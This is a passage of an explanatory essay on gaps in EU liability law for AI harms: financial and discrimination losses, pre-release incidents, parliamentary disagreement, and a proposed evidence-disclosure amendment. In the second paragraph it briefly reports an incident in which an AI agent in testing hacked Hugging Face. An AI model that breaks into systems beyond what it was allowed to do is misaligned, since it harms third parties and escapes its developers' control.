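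The gap is easiest to see when nobody is hurt, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. An applicant rejected by biased software therefore has no claim under it, and neither does a hotel that loses bookings because its boiler's AI system shut down the heating. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for physical injury but not for money the agent loses.

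Incidents during testing have revived the debate over who is responsible if an AI agent causes harm before its developer has released it, a question raised in the podcast discussion *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Product Liability Directive offers little help, because Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company harmed by an agent, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agent hacked it, cannot claim under the directive at all.

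Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules, even within the centrist groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the article, a Green member argues that if a phone charger explodes at home, "we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair, but product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so the example is a better argument for the EU's existing Product Liability Directive than for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

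There are reasonable arguments against a second directive. The new product liability rules are untested, and they already cover the injuries that worry people most. Even with a presumption of causation, courts would still have had to work out which company in a long supply chain was at fault. EU employment law also helps some victims without any special rule for AI, since an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But this rule does not give the applicant a claim against the software's maker, and the hotel would still depend on its contract.

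The 2022 proposal would have added little for the child in the ride-on car. The toy company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to disclose its evidence anyway, and the proposal did not list model companies among those who could have to disclose evidence. A short amendment letting courts order the supplier of any AI component to disclose evidence, even if the claimant had not sued that supplier, would help the child more than reviving the 2022 text. It would also help the toy company, which will need the same evidence when it tries to recover its money.
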